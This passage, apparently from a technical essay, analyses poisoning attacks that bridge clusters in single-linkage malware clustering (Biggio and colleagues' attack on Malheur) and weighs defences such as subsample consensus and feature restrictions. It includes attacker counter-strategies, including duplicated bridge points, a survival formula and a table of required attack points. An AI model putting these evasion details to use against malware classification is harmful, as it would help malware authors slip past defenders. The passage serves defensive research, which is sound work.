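The 2014 attack on Malheur might be easier to undo in this way, because Biggio and colleagues discarded any candidate whose features matched those of an existing point. They did so because duplicates could weaken the attack on ordinary single linkage. An attacker facing bridge removal or a density requirement would add duplicates instead. If the defender first removed identical vectors, the attacker could make each copy different by adding one harmless action.

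Doubling the chain might not defeat Crussell and Kegelmeyer's classifier, which measures how unusual each point is, not whether it holds a cluster together.

### Clustering random subsamples

Another approach, a form of consensus clustering, is to cluster many random subsamples and keep two points together only if they share a cluster in most of the subsamples that contain both. If each subsample keeps half the data, all three points of a three-point bridge appear in only about one subsample in eight, so the two real clusters stay apart in most subsamples.

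Copies defeat this defence too. With c copies at each of m positions, and a probability p that any given point is in the subsample, the bridge survives with probability

(1 − (1 − p)^c)^m

The table shows how many points the attacker needs for a three-position bridge to survive in more than half of the subsamples.

| Share of data in each subsample | Copies at each position | Attack points in total |
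|---|---|---|
| All the data | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 8 | 24 |
| 10% | 15 | 45 |

The defender can also require more agreement between subsamples. If two points must share a cluster in 90 percent of the half-size subsamples, the attacker needs five copies at each of the three positions, or 15 points in total.

Both changes also damage thin or small clusters. Suppose a genuine cluster is a line of points 0.2 apart and the cutoff is 0.3. Leaving out any interior point creates a gap of 0.4, so a subsample of half the data breaks the line in many places. A 10 percent subsample contains, on average, only one point from a cluster of ten. Raising the cutoff to compensate would also let the attacker space bridge points farther apart.

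Balcan and colleagues use sampling for a different purpose, to make large data sets manageable. They run the algorithm on a single random sample and use the result to place the remaining points. According to *Hierarchical and Density-based Causal Clustering* (2024), which restates the result, the required sample size does not depend on the size of the full data set. Sampling doesn't reduce the expected share of bad points, so the protection still comes from comparing neighbourhoods.

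### Restricting what a contributor can change

After their attack stalled on the newer malware, Biggio and colleagues suggested restricting the features and the number of changes an attacker can make to a sample. They did not test either restriction as a defence, but under the right conditions each can make a bridge impossible, however many points the attacker adds.

Suppose two clusters are 1.0 apart, differing by 0.8 on features an attacker controls and by 0.6 on features that are fixed (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). If every attack sample matches one cluster or the other on the fixed features, any chain between the clusters must include a step of at least 0.6. At a cutoff of 0.5, no number of samples can join them, whereas an attacker who controlled all the features would need only one.

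The attacker can get around this by finding a genuine sample whose fixed values lie between those of the clusters. In the example, one sample with fixed values halfway between them is enough, since the attacker can set the other features halfway too. Suitable fixed features may also be hard to find. A malware author controls everything the program does, so the defender would need outside information, such as how many independent users reported it. An attacker with many accounts could influence the number of reports, and that number may not help to distinguish one malware family from another.

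Fixing a feature is different from deleting it. If the defender deletes the features that contributors control, the clusters are only 0.6 apart, and any two families that differed only in those features would merge even without an attack.

Limiting how far an attacker can alter samples has a similar effect. If every attack sample must stay within d_max of a clean one, a bridge is impossible when the gap is wider than 2d_max + h. With a gap of 1.0 and a cutoff h of 0.3, the defender would have to keep d_max below 0.35. Such a limit is hard to enforce on a service that accepts public submissions, because the defender sees only the altered program and may have no original to compare it with. An attacker could also release a modified program as a new one and then modify it again.

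In 2013, Biggio and colleagues also proposed treating clustering as a game in which the designer chooses an algorithm while anticipating the attacker's best response. Researchers had already done this for classification and regression, but Biggio and colleagues left the clustering version to future work.
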